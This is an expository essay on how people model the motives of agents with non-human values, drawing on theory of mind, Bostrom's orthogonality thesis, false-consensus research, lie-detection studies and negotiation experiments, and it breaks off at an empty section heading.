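# Modelling the motives of agents whose values differ from human values

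## What it means to model a motive

Modelling a motive means working out what an agent wants and using that to predict what it will do. People routinely do this with one another, mostly without noticing, which is easier because they want much the same things. The task gets harder the more the agent's values differ from the predictor's, as they may with an unusual person, an animal, a hypothetical alien or an AI system.

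A householder who has never stolen anything can still predict that a burglar will prefer a dark house to a lit one, take the jewellery before the sofa, and run if he hears a siren. The householder disapproves of the burglar but shares most of his motives, including the wish for money and the fear of prison. He shares far less with an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this imaginary goal, among others, to show how far a mind could depart from the human pattern. The agent might also take the jewellery, if it could sell it to buy wire, but it would run from the siren only if capture would mean fewer paperclips. A burglar who finds a child asleep upstairs may leave out of pity or shame, which would not motivate this agent. The householder can still predict what the agent will do, but he has to derive each prediction from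 its goal and cannot consult his own reactions.

A motive is whatever moves an agent to act, such as a desire, an aversion or a standing goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes final goals as the ones to which an agent tailors everything else it does. The burglar wants jewellery for money, and money for food, comfort or a good time. The chain ends there because, as the philosopher Dennett observes in *True Believers* (1981), nobody is supposed to need an ulterior motive for wanting comfort or the absence of pain. An observer who sees only the theft cannot tell the burglar from the paperclip agent, because they have the same instrumental goals. Their behaviour differs later,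 when the burglar has enough money and takes a holiday, while the agent buys wire and steals again.

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Philosophers also call it mindreading or folk psychology. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the shop. An observer who knows this can explain why he has gone out, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. Researchers broadly agree that people do this but disagree about how.

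### Simulation, theory and the assumption of rational action

One answer is that people predict what others will do by using their own minds to simulate them. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender. In simulation, the predictor pretends to have the other person's supposed beliefs and desires, and uses her own decision-making to reach a decision, which she does not act on. She then expects the other person to decide the same way. To predict the burglar, she pretends to need money, to believe that the house is empty and to fear being seen, and finds herself choosing the back door. She needs no store of facts about how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision-making instead.

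Gordon and Goldman disagree about how this process works. On Goldman's account, the predictor simulates a state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks she can often skip the last two steps. She can imagine being the burglar in his situation, as an actor would, rather than imagining herself in it. The difference matters when the two people have different values. Simulation theorists hold that people expect others to think and want as they do until something suggests otherwise. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice may remember an acquaintance's odd remarks and tastes, try to imagine the outlook behind them, and conclude that he will vote for candidate B. She has to keep her own preferences out of the simulation, which takes effort, so the theory predicts that people will err towards assuming others share their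 preferences.

Theory-theory is the rival view that people predict one another by means of an implicit theory of psychology. The philosopher Adam Morton named it in 1980, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*. The theory consists of rules that link what people perceive, believe and want to what they do. A typical rule is that if someone desires an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. Most people could not state these rules, just as most speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar. Some theory-theorists think children build the theory as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses, while others think its core is innate.

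Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory, compared theory and simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and watch what it does. Simulation is like the second method, except that the predictor already has a model, her own mind. Defenders of simulation count this simplicity in its favour. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the rule that a theory-theorist would need to predict what someone will do about a lost credit card. The rule has several nested conditions, and it seems far-fetched that anyone consults it when asking what she would do herself.

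Dennett objected that simulation is only theory in disguise. A person who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can imagine only what her knowledge of physics supplies, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman concede the point about the bridge, but reply that although imitating a radically different system requires a theory of it, imitating a similar system requires only running a similar process. The philosopher Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then be relying on a general principle that human beings are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. Defenders of simulation reply that it can work because people are similar, whether or not the simulator believes that they are, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure and needs no knowledge of chemistry. This seems right, but if simulation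 does not depend on checking for similarity, the simulator may give equally confident answers about agents who are not similar.

Simulation depends mainly on the simulator and the agent having similar mental processes. Beliefs and desires are inputs to those processes, and the simulator can in principle replace her own with the agent's. She depends on shared values only for the inputs she doesn't replace, though in practice that is most of them.

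A third account, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, starts from what would make sense for the agent to do. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on a thing's constitution and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which bases them on what the thing is for. The design stance is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring, but not what it will do when full of liquid helium. For the intentional stance to work, the agent does not need a brain like the predictor's. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett applies it to any system whose behaviour it successfully predicts, "whatever its innards", including clams and chess computers.

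The weak point for modelling agents with non-human values is the step about desires. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that the agent ought to have, which for people are survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The burglar fits this list. Dennett says that anything bizarre or self-destructive needs a special story to support it. The prediction for the paperclip agent depends entirely on such a story, and the rule doesn't help us find one.

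In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, the developmental psychologists Gergely and Csibra (2003) propose a simpler version, which they think one-year-olds already use. It relates an action, an end state and the constraints of the situation, without referring to beliefs or desires. The infant assumes that agents reach their goals by efficient means. In a typical experiment, infants watch a shape on a screen jump over a barrier to reach another shape. They then expect it to go straight across once the barrier is gone. Infants apply the same reasoning to hands, puppets and robots.

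Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, set out what an observer must assume to infer a goal from an action. The action alone never determines the goal. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. An observer who simulates the actor narrows the choice by assuming that the actor shares her preferences and bodily limits. Csibra and Gergely conclude that simulation is useless where this assumption is plainly false, as with a non-human actor, which is a little too strong if the observer can adjust the preferences and limits she simulates. She can instead assume that the actor pursues its goal efficiently. This works for non-human actors too, but she has to know what the actor can do and what stands in its way, and she will be misled if the actor is clumsy or wasteful. Inverse planning, the formal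 method of inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible, developed from this approach.

The accounts require different knowledge of the target. Someone who simulates the target needs a mind that works like the target's, and has to make any corrections that the target's situation and values require. Someone who relies on a theory needs rules that are true of the target. Rules learned from human beings may not be, although she can revise them with new evidence. Someone who assumes rational action needs to know the target's goal, information and constraints, and needs the target to be reasonably efficient.

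Many researchers now think that people combine theory and simulation, and Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, notes several calls to stop treating them as a choice. Heal's way of dividing the work between them is the most useful here. She reserves simulation for rational steps between states that have content, such as the step from wanting sushi and knowing a restaurant's number to ringing the restaurant. Predicting what a drug will do to someone's mood requires information, because the effect is merely causal. By the same division, a person who knows that an agent wants paperclips can work out by simulation that it will look for wire, but she cannot use simulation to find out that it wants paperclips.

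### How values can differ

To say that an agent has different values covers at least three situations, and they cause different trouble for a predictor.

An agent may have the same goals as the predictor but weight them differently. A burglar likes money and dislikes prison, as a householder does, but cares less about other people's property. The predictor already has all of these goals and only needs to change their weights. Even extreme weights leave many motives unchanged. A collector who ruins himself for rare stamps still gets tired and hungry, and probably still likes to show off his collection.

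An agent may also lack a goal that humans usually have. Bostrom points out that a designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. To predict that choice, the predictor has to know that he lacks this concern and remove it from her simulation. He is ordinary for most purposes, so an acquaintance could predict him correctly for years before he faced a choice involving pain or pleasure on a Tuesday.

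Finally, the agent may have an alien motive, meaning a final goal that human beings do not have at all. Bostrom's examples, besides making paperclips, are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. Changing the proportions of human values cannot produce such a goal, so the predictor must learn of it from the agent's designers, its behaviour or its statements. Even then she may not know the details of the goal, such as whether a bent paperclip counts or whether the agent would accept a million paperclips now over two million later. If the goal were human, she could guess these details from her own case.

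An agent that weighs human goals differently, or lacks some of them, still partly shares human values, and it can also have an alien motive. An agent with ordinary human wants and an added passion for counting sand would be easy to predict on most days. The paperclip agent is so hard to predict because it has an alien motive and no human ones.

### Whether intelligence limits the choice of goals

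Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent agent could want something that seems pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, may be irrational in some richer sense, but he could still be very good at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

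One argument for the thesis draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning more would not by itself give an agent new final goals. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume, because an agent with a strong enough standing desire could act on that desire whatever it came to believe. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

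The thesis is disputed. Some moral realists hold that there are moral facts that would motivate any agent that fully understood them. The physicist Max Tegmark has questioned whether a goal framed in human concepts would stay well defined for a machine that had outgrown those concepts.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He expects an evolved alien to share some of our concerns, such as food, injury and offspring, because evolution would have shaped it too. An artificial mind need not share any of them, and he thought in 2012 that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human ones. The thesis could be true even if he was wrong about that engineering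 question. It also doesn't imply that strange agents are unpredictable, because a wide range of final goals would give an agent some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence.

### Predicting, sympathising and judging

A predictor needs to distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another agent feels or wants, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it, though everyday speech confuses them. A householder guessing which window a burglar will try needs only cognitive empathy. Simulation theorists sometimes describe their method as a kind of empathy, but they don't mean to imply kindness, since a chess player also puts herself in her opponent's place in order to win.

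Judgement is harder to separate from modelling a motive, because people often look for a goal in order to assign blame. Csibra and Gergely note that people hold an actor more responsible for what he intended than for side effects, and that infants and chimpanzees are sensitive to the same distinction. Dennett's rule also uses an evaluative word, since it concerns the desires an agent *ought* to have. He means the desires that would make sense for such a creature, not the morally right ones, but with human beings the two are easy to confuse. The confusion does more harm with the paperclip agent, because someone who finds its goal worthless may start to expect that the agent will come to find it worthless too, and will stop.

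## Predicting others from oneself

Suppose a woman wants to know whether her brother will accept a job in another city. To simulate him, she works out what he believes about the job and what he wants from life, imagines having those beliefs and desires, and reaches a decision. She has to ignore anything she knows that he doesn't, such as a rumour that the firm is about to close. She also has to allow for their differences. He may care more about money, for example, and less about leaving his friends. She then predicts that he will decide as she did.

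### Where a simulation goes wrong

When a woman predicts a man's decision by simulating it, she may start from the wrong beliefs and desires. Running the simulation won't reveal the mistake, because she can reach a decision as easily from wrong inputs as from right ones. Where she has no information about him, she tends to use her own preferences. For example, if she loves the sea and is predicting whether he will take a job in a coastal city, she may count the location in the job's favour without noticing that she has never asked whether he likes the sea.

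Her decision-making may also work differently from his, or be in a different state. She is thinking about the job calmly on a Sunday afternoon, but he may decide in the evening, after a quarrel with his boss. If anger changes how he weighs his options, she can get all his beliefs and desires right and still predict the wrong decision.

Adults also find it hard to keep their own knowledge out of their predictions about others. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, gave people a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside to play. Her sister then moves it to a red container and rearranges the room. Vicki hasn't seen this, so she should expect to find the violin in the blue container. In the experiment where instructions made the largest difference, out of four that used this task, students without special instructions put the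 chance that she would look first in the red container at 39 per cent on average, while students told to put themselves in Vicki's shoes put it at 28 per cent. Some of that 28 per cent may be reasonable doubt about what a child does when the containers have moved, but the fall from 39 suggests that the first group's own knowledge had influenced its estimates.

Epley and colleagues described the wider pattern in 2004 as egocentric anchoring and adjustment. On this account, a person starts from her own view of a situation, then adjusts it to allow for the other person's. According to a summary of the research by Eyal and colleagues, this adjustment takes time, motivation and attention, and people who are short of any of these rely more on their own view. Reminding them that people differ may not be enough. Earlier experiments had suggested that speakers who first think about how they differ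 from others are more likely to adopt another person's viewpoint. *Changing views* (2019) reports a failed attempt to repeat this result. Speakers who had focused on differences described an object's location from their own viewpoint as often as those who had focused on similarities.

Even a well-run simulation gives the woman a single decision without showing how likely her brother is to make it. If she found the choice easy, she may conclude that he will find it easy too.

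### The false consensus effect

Psychologists have measured how far people's own choices affect their predictions of what others will choose. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper whether she likes the store, reveals that a crew has filmed her friendly answer, and asks her to let the chain use the film in a commercial. The students estimated how many of their peers would agree, and then gave their own choice. Those who would agree expected 76 per cent of their peers to agree, while those who would refuse expected 57 per cent to agree. The gap was in the same direction for all four stories and averaged 17 percentage points.

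To test whether the effect held for a real decision, the researchers asked 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed, and on average they thought that 62 per cent of students would do the same. Those who refused thought that 33 per cent would agree.

The claim is about relative estimates. Ross and colleagues accept that a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows few people would do the same. They expect only that he will think it less unusual than other people do.

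The students also rated the personalities of one person who had supposedly worn the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the refuser, while students who had agreed drew roughly equally strong conclusions about both. A predictor may therefore be too quick to attribute a choice she would not have made to an odd character. The person may have wanted something ordinary, or known something she did not.

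Later researchers have found the effect many times. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues that covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. It also lists possible causes, including that people tend to spend time with others like themselves and that the option they would choose comes to mind more easily than the alternative. Working in politics doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Furnas and LaPira (2024) found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites had perceptions of public opinion that reflected their own views. Steiner and colleagues (2025) found that populist views and distrust of political elites are more common among people who overestimate how widely their own politics are shared, though this doesn't establish which causes which.

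### When projection is sound statistics

If people who would wear the board and people who would refuse give different estimates, at least one group must be wrong about the percentage. But they may both have reasoned well, because, as Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989, they have different evidence. Each person has observed one human being facing the choice, herself. Dawes (1999) explains that correlation is symmetric, so if the frequency of a behaviour in a population helps predict what an individual will do, what an individual does also helps predict the frequency. He adds that psychologists speak of a "false consensus effect" only when that individual is oneself.

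How much she should infer from her own choice depends on what she knew before. Let θ be the proportion of people who choose some option X, and suppose she has no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Her forecast that another person will choose X is the average of these values, which is 1/2. She then finds that she would choose X herself. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, she now weights each value of θ by the probability it gave to her choice, which is θ itself. A value of 0.8 counts four times as much as a value of 0.2. The weights must add up to one, so the new probability density is 2θ, and her forecast for the other person becomes

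∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives Dawes's general formula: after k choices of X in n observations, the forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If people know only their own choice, those who would choose X should forecast 2/3 and those who would refuse should forecast 1/3, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap among the Stanford students who faced the real sandwich board was 29 points, so the gap alone does not show that they were biased.

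The assumption of complete ignorance matters a good deal, and it hardly fits students guessing about other students at their own university. Someone who has already seen twenty people make the choice, ten each way, also has a forecast of 1/2, but adding her own choice of X should move it only to 12/23, or about 52 per cent.

In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (2019), the economist Christoph Vanberg reaches a conclusion similar to Dawes's with a different model. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person has a private taste that matches the state with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. A person's own taste is evidence about the state, and so about everyone else's taste. She should therefore expect another person to share her taste with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 if p is 0.8. In Vanberg's example, a person who tries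 an unfamiliar food has carried out a small experiment on how members of her culture or species will react.

Vanberg argues that people with unusual tastes should eventually learn not to project them onto others, but only in situations they meet repeatedly. Vanberg therefore predicts that this projection will disappear when people repeat a game and learn what others did.

### How people use their own choices

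Krueger and Clement had already tested whether people reason as Dawes described, or project for some other reason and merely end up near the right answer. In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many participants had agreed to wear the board. The students then imagined meeting, by chance, one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally twenty. After twenty agreements and no refusals, Dawes's formula gives a forecast of 21/22, or 95 per cent, and a student's own choice should change the forecast by less than five points. But students who would have worn the board estimated 67 per cent, and those who would have refused estimated 52 per cent.

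Part of the error arises because people are generally too cautious when they draw conclusions from samples. Another group of students imagined drawing twenty blue chips from an urn of red and blue ones and estimated the share of blue chips at 84 per cent, when it should also have been 95. This caution cannot explain why the two groups of students in the sandwich-board task were still 15 points apart. The students in that task seem to have treated their own choice as a special kind of evidence.

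A second experiment tested this more directly. Ninety-seven students indicated whether criticism hurt them terribly and estimated how many people would agree that it did. They then learned the answer of another student, whom they believed the computer had picked at random. The two answers should have counted equally, but a student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 points, while the other student's answer shifted it by fewer than 10. The students expected the other person to project but apparently did not suspect that they were doing it too.

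In a further experiment, neither an explanation of the bias nor feedback on each estimate reduced students' tendency to overestimate agreement with their own answers. The 122 students gave their own answers to 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated how many adults would agree with each one. Some first read the explanation, some saw the correct figure after every estimate, and some had both. These results count against Vanberg's prediction, although the students were not playing a repeated game.

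The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that projection is useful. The students' estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students projected too much, but without projecting they would have had almost no accuracy. They also did not know when their own answers were a good guide to other people's, since those whose answers were typical of the population projected no more than those whose answers were unusual.

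### When the target may not belong to the same population

Dawes's calculation assumes that the person making the forecast and the target belong to the same population. Suppose she thinks this is true only with probability s. If it is false, her own choice has no bearing on the target's, and her forecast stays at 1/2. Combining the two cases gives

s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = 1/2 + s/6.

The forecast is 2/3 when s is 1, as before, and falls to about 58 per cent when s is 1/2. When s is 0, as it may be for the alien minds that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about, the forecast is 1/2 and her own reaction is no evidence of what the target will choose. This doesn't mean that the target will choose at random or do the opposite of what she would do. She may still be able to predict the choice from other evidence, such as the target's known goal.

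Experience of other people doesn't solve the problem. If she has watched twenty people all choose X, her forecast for another person should be 21/22, but her forecast for the doubtful target should be 1/2 + 5s/11, which is still 1/2 when s is 0. If she wrongly takes s to be 1, her experience makes her forecast worse, because she will be 95 per cent confident instead of the 67 per cent she would have been from her own choice alone.

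In practice, s varies from one choice to another even for a single target. Human reactions may help predict whether the paperclip agent will run from a siren, but not whether it will leave a house where a child is asleep. A predictor who sees it run may conclude from weak evidence that it is like her in general. Even if a single value of s covered all its choices and she started at 1/2, one choice that matched her own should raise s only to 4/7, because a match has a probability of 2/3 if the target belongs to her population and 1/2 if it doesn't.

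People make some allowance for group membership. Krueger and Clement report an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger in which people projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto out-groups. People can also allow for too much difference. In a 1987 study by Hoch, which Eyal and colleagues describe, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by giving their own. Spouses tend to have similar opinions, so correcting for differences added more error than it removed.

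### Imagining a perspective and asking about it

Many people believe that they would understand others better if they tried harder to imagine being them. When Eyal and colleagues described tests of this idea to 336 people, 68 per cent expected participants told to take the other person's perspective to do better than participants given no instructions.

In the first 15 of the 25 experiments, telling participants to imagine another person's perspective did not reliably help them judge that person. They mostly judged strangers' emotions from pictures of faces, eyes or postures, but in some experiments they had to tell real smiles from fake ones or spot lies. Participants given the instruction tried harder but were less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss was not consistent, and in one test of fake smiles the instruction significantly improved accuracy, so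 it would be rash to conclude that imagining another person's perspective does harm.

Participants knew almost nothing about these strangers, so they may have had too little to work with. In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met and talked to. Even so, across these experiments the instruction made predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and had no reliable effect on the other two. Knowing the person seems to have mattered more. In one experiment, participants without the instruction made predictions that correlated at 0.33 with their partners' answers to a list of opinion statements. When participants predicted strangers' answers to the same list, the correlation was 0.07.

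The experiments tested whether a deliberate effort to imagine another person's perspective improves on what people already do. It seems not to, presumably because the effort adds no new information about the person. These results do not show that simulation is useless, because participants who did not receive the instruction may well have been simulating too.

The final experiment compared imagining a partner's life with asking the partner about their opinions. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about either all of the statements or half of them. The table gives Eyal and colleagues' averages, with two figures where separate groups asked about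 different halves of the list.

| What the predictor did first | Error in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking unsurprisingly worked, since these predictors had more or less heard the answers, though in words and not as numbers on the scale. The last column shows that every group greatly overestimated its own accuracy, and that people who had asked were not reliably more confident than people who had only imagined. Someone who has imagined her partner's views therefore can't use her confidence to judge whether she needs to ask.

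Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were designed to be unrelated, so an answer about one did not help predict another. Asking about something more fundamental could help much more. For example, an honest answer about the paperclip agent's final goal would explain most of what it does.

Asking has its own limits. Eyal and colleagues note that people's reports are sometimes inaccurate, for example when they try to explain their mental processes. Asking also requires a target who can answer and has no reason to lie, which a householder can't assume of a burglar.

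## How people anticipate hostile and deceptive humans

Suppose a man rings a woman's doorbell, says he works for the water company and asks to check the pipes in her kitchen. He may be telling the truth, or he may be planning to steal from her. Asking him won't help, because an engineer and a thief would give the same answer. She can still predict a good deal about him, but nearly every method she has depends on assuming that he wants, fears or cares about something that she does too.

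### What the person stands to gain

The simplest way to anticipate a deceptive person is to ask what they would gain. Suppose a man who says he is an engineer asks a woman to let him in. A real engineer would gain only his ordinary day's pay, but a thief would gain whatever he could carry out under his jacket, so she should worry about her handbag. She reaches this conclusion by assuming only that a thief likes money and would rather get it with little trouble.

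The method is less reliable in reverse. If the handbag disappears, everyone who was in the house that day stood to gain by taking it, but most of them are innocent. She may also overlook a gain that isn't money. A man with a grudge against her husband might want revenge, which is a familiar motive, but she has no reason to consider it until she learns about the grudge.

### Motives for lying

A listener can also suspect a lie when the speaker has a motive to tell one. This assumes that people rarely lie for the sake of lying, and do it to get something that the truth would not get them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine includes this idea in a general account of deception, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. He holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that they believe one another unless something triggers suspicion. Usually it doesn't occur to the listener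 that a statement might be false. Levine at first attributed this trust to lazy thinking. He now considers it useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, although it leaves people open to deception by the occasional liar.

Levine, Kim and Hamel tested the claim about honesty in three experiments, published in 2010. In one, 66 people chose between honest and deceptive messages for a range of situations, and in another, 66 people wrote their own. In the third, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money, and an interviewer then questioned them about cheating. When people could get what they needed by telling the truth, 98.5 to 100 per cent were honest. When the truth would have caused them problems, 60 to 64 per cent lied.

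From these figures alone, an observer could predict honesty when the truth suited the speaker and lies when it didn't. If the two situations were equally common, she would be right about 80 per cent of the time without seeing or hearing any of the speakers. She would do worse in ordinary life, where she would have to work out who had a motive to lie. More than a third of people were honest even when it didn't suit them, so a motive to lie is a reason to check a statement but doesn't prove it false.

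Verschuere and Shalvi (2014) suggest in *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?* that lying may be the automatic response when it brings a large personal gain. If so, honesty does not always come first, and a listener has even more reason to look for a motive. She should also consider the speaker's record, since people differ in how readily they lie. According to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, a few prolific liars tell most lies.

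### Signs of fear and guilt

The woman at the door might watch the man's face instead. She would be assuming that lying makes him afraid of being caught, or ashamed of himself, and that the feeling will show.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others, nearly always strangers, were lying. The judges had no special training or equipment, and were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

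At this level of skill, an impression that someone is lying is very weak evidence when lies are rare. Suppose that one statement in ten is a lie, and that a listener judges as accurately as people did in the experiments. Out of 1,000 statements, she will correctly identify 47 of the 100 lies, but she will also mistake 351 of the 900 truths for lies. When she judges a statement to be a lie, the probability that it is one rises only from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

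Professional experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. In 19 studies, police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts judged the same statements as people without such experience, and were no more accurate. Watching someone closely does not seem to help either. People who saw a silent video were close to chance, and those who only heard the speaker did slightly better.

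Bond and DePaulo explain much of people's difficulty in detecting lies by a double standard. People regard their own lies as practical and easy to excuse, but imagine that other liars are anxious and tormented by guilt. They therefore look for signs of anxiety and guilt, though most everyday lies cause little of either. People would predict better here if they projected more of their own experience of lying onto others, because that experience is a better guide than the stereotype.

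Honest people can also look anxious because they fear that nobody will believe them. When speakers had little reason to care whether viewers believed them, 54 per cent of the viewers of silent videos judged them truthful, compared with 47 per cent when the speakers had a stronger reason to care. Some people look dishonest most of the time. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) gives the example of an honest autistic person whose manner may strike others as deceptive. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which people were more likely to believe liars who seemed credible than truth-tellers who did not.

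A liar's manner does sometimes give them away. Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to tell lies from truths, though small in percentage terms, is a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. Levine attributes it to a few people who usually give themselves away when they lie, while most people lie fairly well. The woman may meet a thief who is bad at lying, but she can't count on it.

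Listeners seem to be better at telling lies from truth when they know something about the subject. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69 per cent when the interviews they watched concerned issues on their own campuses. Levine also cites several experiments in which useful context raised accuracy to up to 75 per cent. Bond and DePaulo, however, had warned that the occasional rate of about 70 per cent in this field was most likely due to chance.

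Context should still help more than manner does. A nervous man looks much the same whether he fears exposure or an unjust accusation, but a listener can compare what he tells her with facts that he doesn't control. Knowing his motives also helps her decide which of his statements to check. Levine advises interviewers to ignore manner, investigate first, and then ask questions whose answers they can verify. In his experiments, merely hearing someone answer questions made people more likely to believe him but no better at judging whether he was honest. He reports that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. The woman at the door would do best to phone the water company, using the number on her bill.

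### Threats

Someone who makes a threat wants to change what another person will do, so she has to predict how he will react. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, argued that a threat works only if it endangers something the other side values. The harm must also depend on what the other side does, because someone who expects to suffer whether or not he complies has no reason to comply.

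Most threats rely on people wanting to stay alive, avoid pain, remain free and keep their property. These wishes are so common that a shopkeeper can put up a sign threatening to prosecute thieves without knowing who will read it. But the sign will hardly deter a homeless man who would welcome a warm cell in January, and a threat of death may attract someone who hopes to be a martyr. In both cases the person making the threat has chosen something she would hate to suffer herself. Persuading the would-be martyr that his death would damage his cause might work better.

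### Bargaining

A person who bargains with an opponent needs to know more about what he values. She assumes that he wants several things, some more than others, and that he will give up a little of one for a lot of another. If she knows how he ranks them, she may find a deal that suits both sides.

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) tested whether negotiators do better by thinking about an opponent's interests or attending to their feelings. The paper calls the first perspective-taking and the second empathy, which roughly correspond to cognitive and affective empathy.

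In one experiment, 76 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and a job when he came back, and the buyer needed managers for the station. If they discovered this, they could agree on a lower price with a job attached. When the experimenters told the buyer to concentrate on his own role, 39 per cent of pairs reached such a deal. The figure was 54 per cent when they told him to imagine what the seller was feeling, and 76 per cent when they told him to work out the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes.

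Only the difference between 39 and 76 per cent was statistically reliable, so the experiment did not firmly establish that perspective-taking was better than empathy. The sellers preferred empathy. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with their treatment at 6.3 when the buyer had thought about their feelings, 5.7 when he had thought about their interests and 5.0 when he had concentrated on his own role.

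Another experiment measured who gained from a deal. A recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues, each worth points to both of them. They wanted the same thing on two issues and opposite things on two others. On the remaining four they disagreed but could trade. For example, the candidate cared more about the bonus, and the recruiter more about the length of holidays. Together they could earn at most 13,200 points. The instructions varied only among the recruiters, and the table gives the average results from Galinsky and colleagues.

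| What the recruiter concentrated on | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Being in the candidate's situation and how it felt | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| What the candidate was thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who thought about the candidate's thoughts did better than those who concentrated on their own role, and so did the candidates they faced. When recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings, only the candidates gained, though the recruiters' loss was small enough to be due to chance. Telling recruiters to imagine a candidate's feelings is not quite telling them to care, so these experiments are an imperfect test of how negotiators fare when they care about their opponents.

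Eyal and colleagues found that imagining another person's perspective did not help people judge that person. The negotiators, however, could talk to each other, so the instruction may have worked mainly by prompting questions. A buyer who wonders why the seller wants to sell is likely to ask him, and Galinsky and colleagues note that in this exercise the buyer has to draw the information out. They also suspect that empathy would be more useful in disputes, where angry people often want to be heard before they will discuss terms.

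### Loyalty and shame

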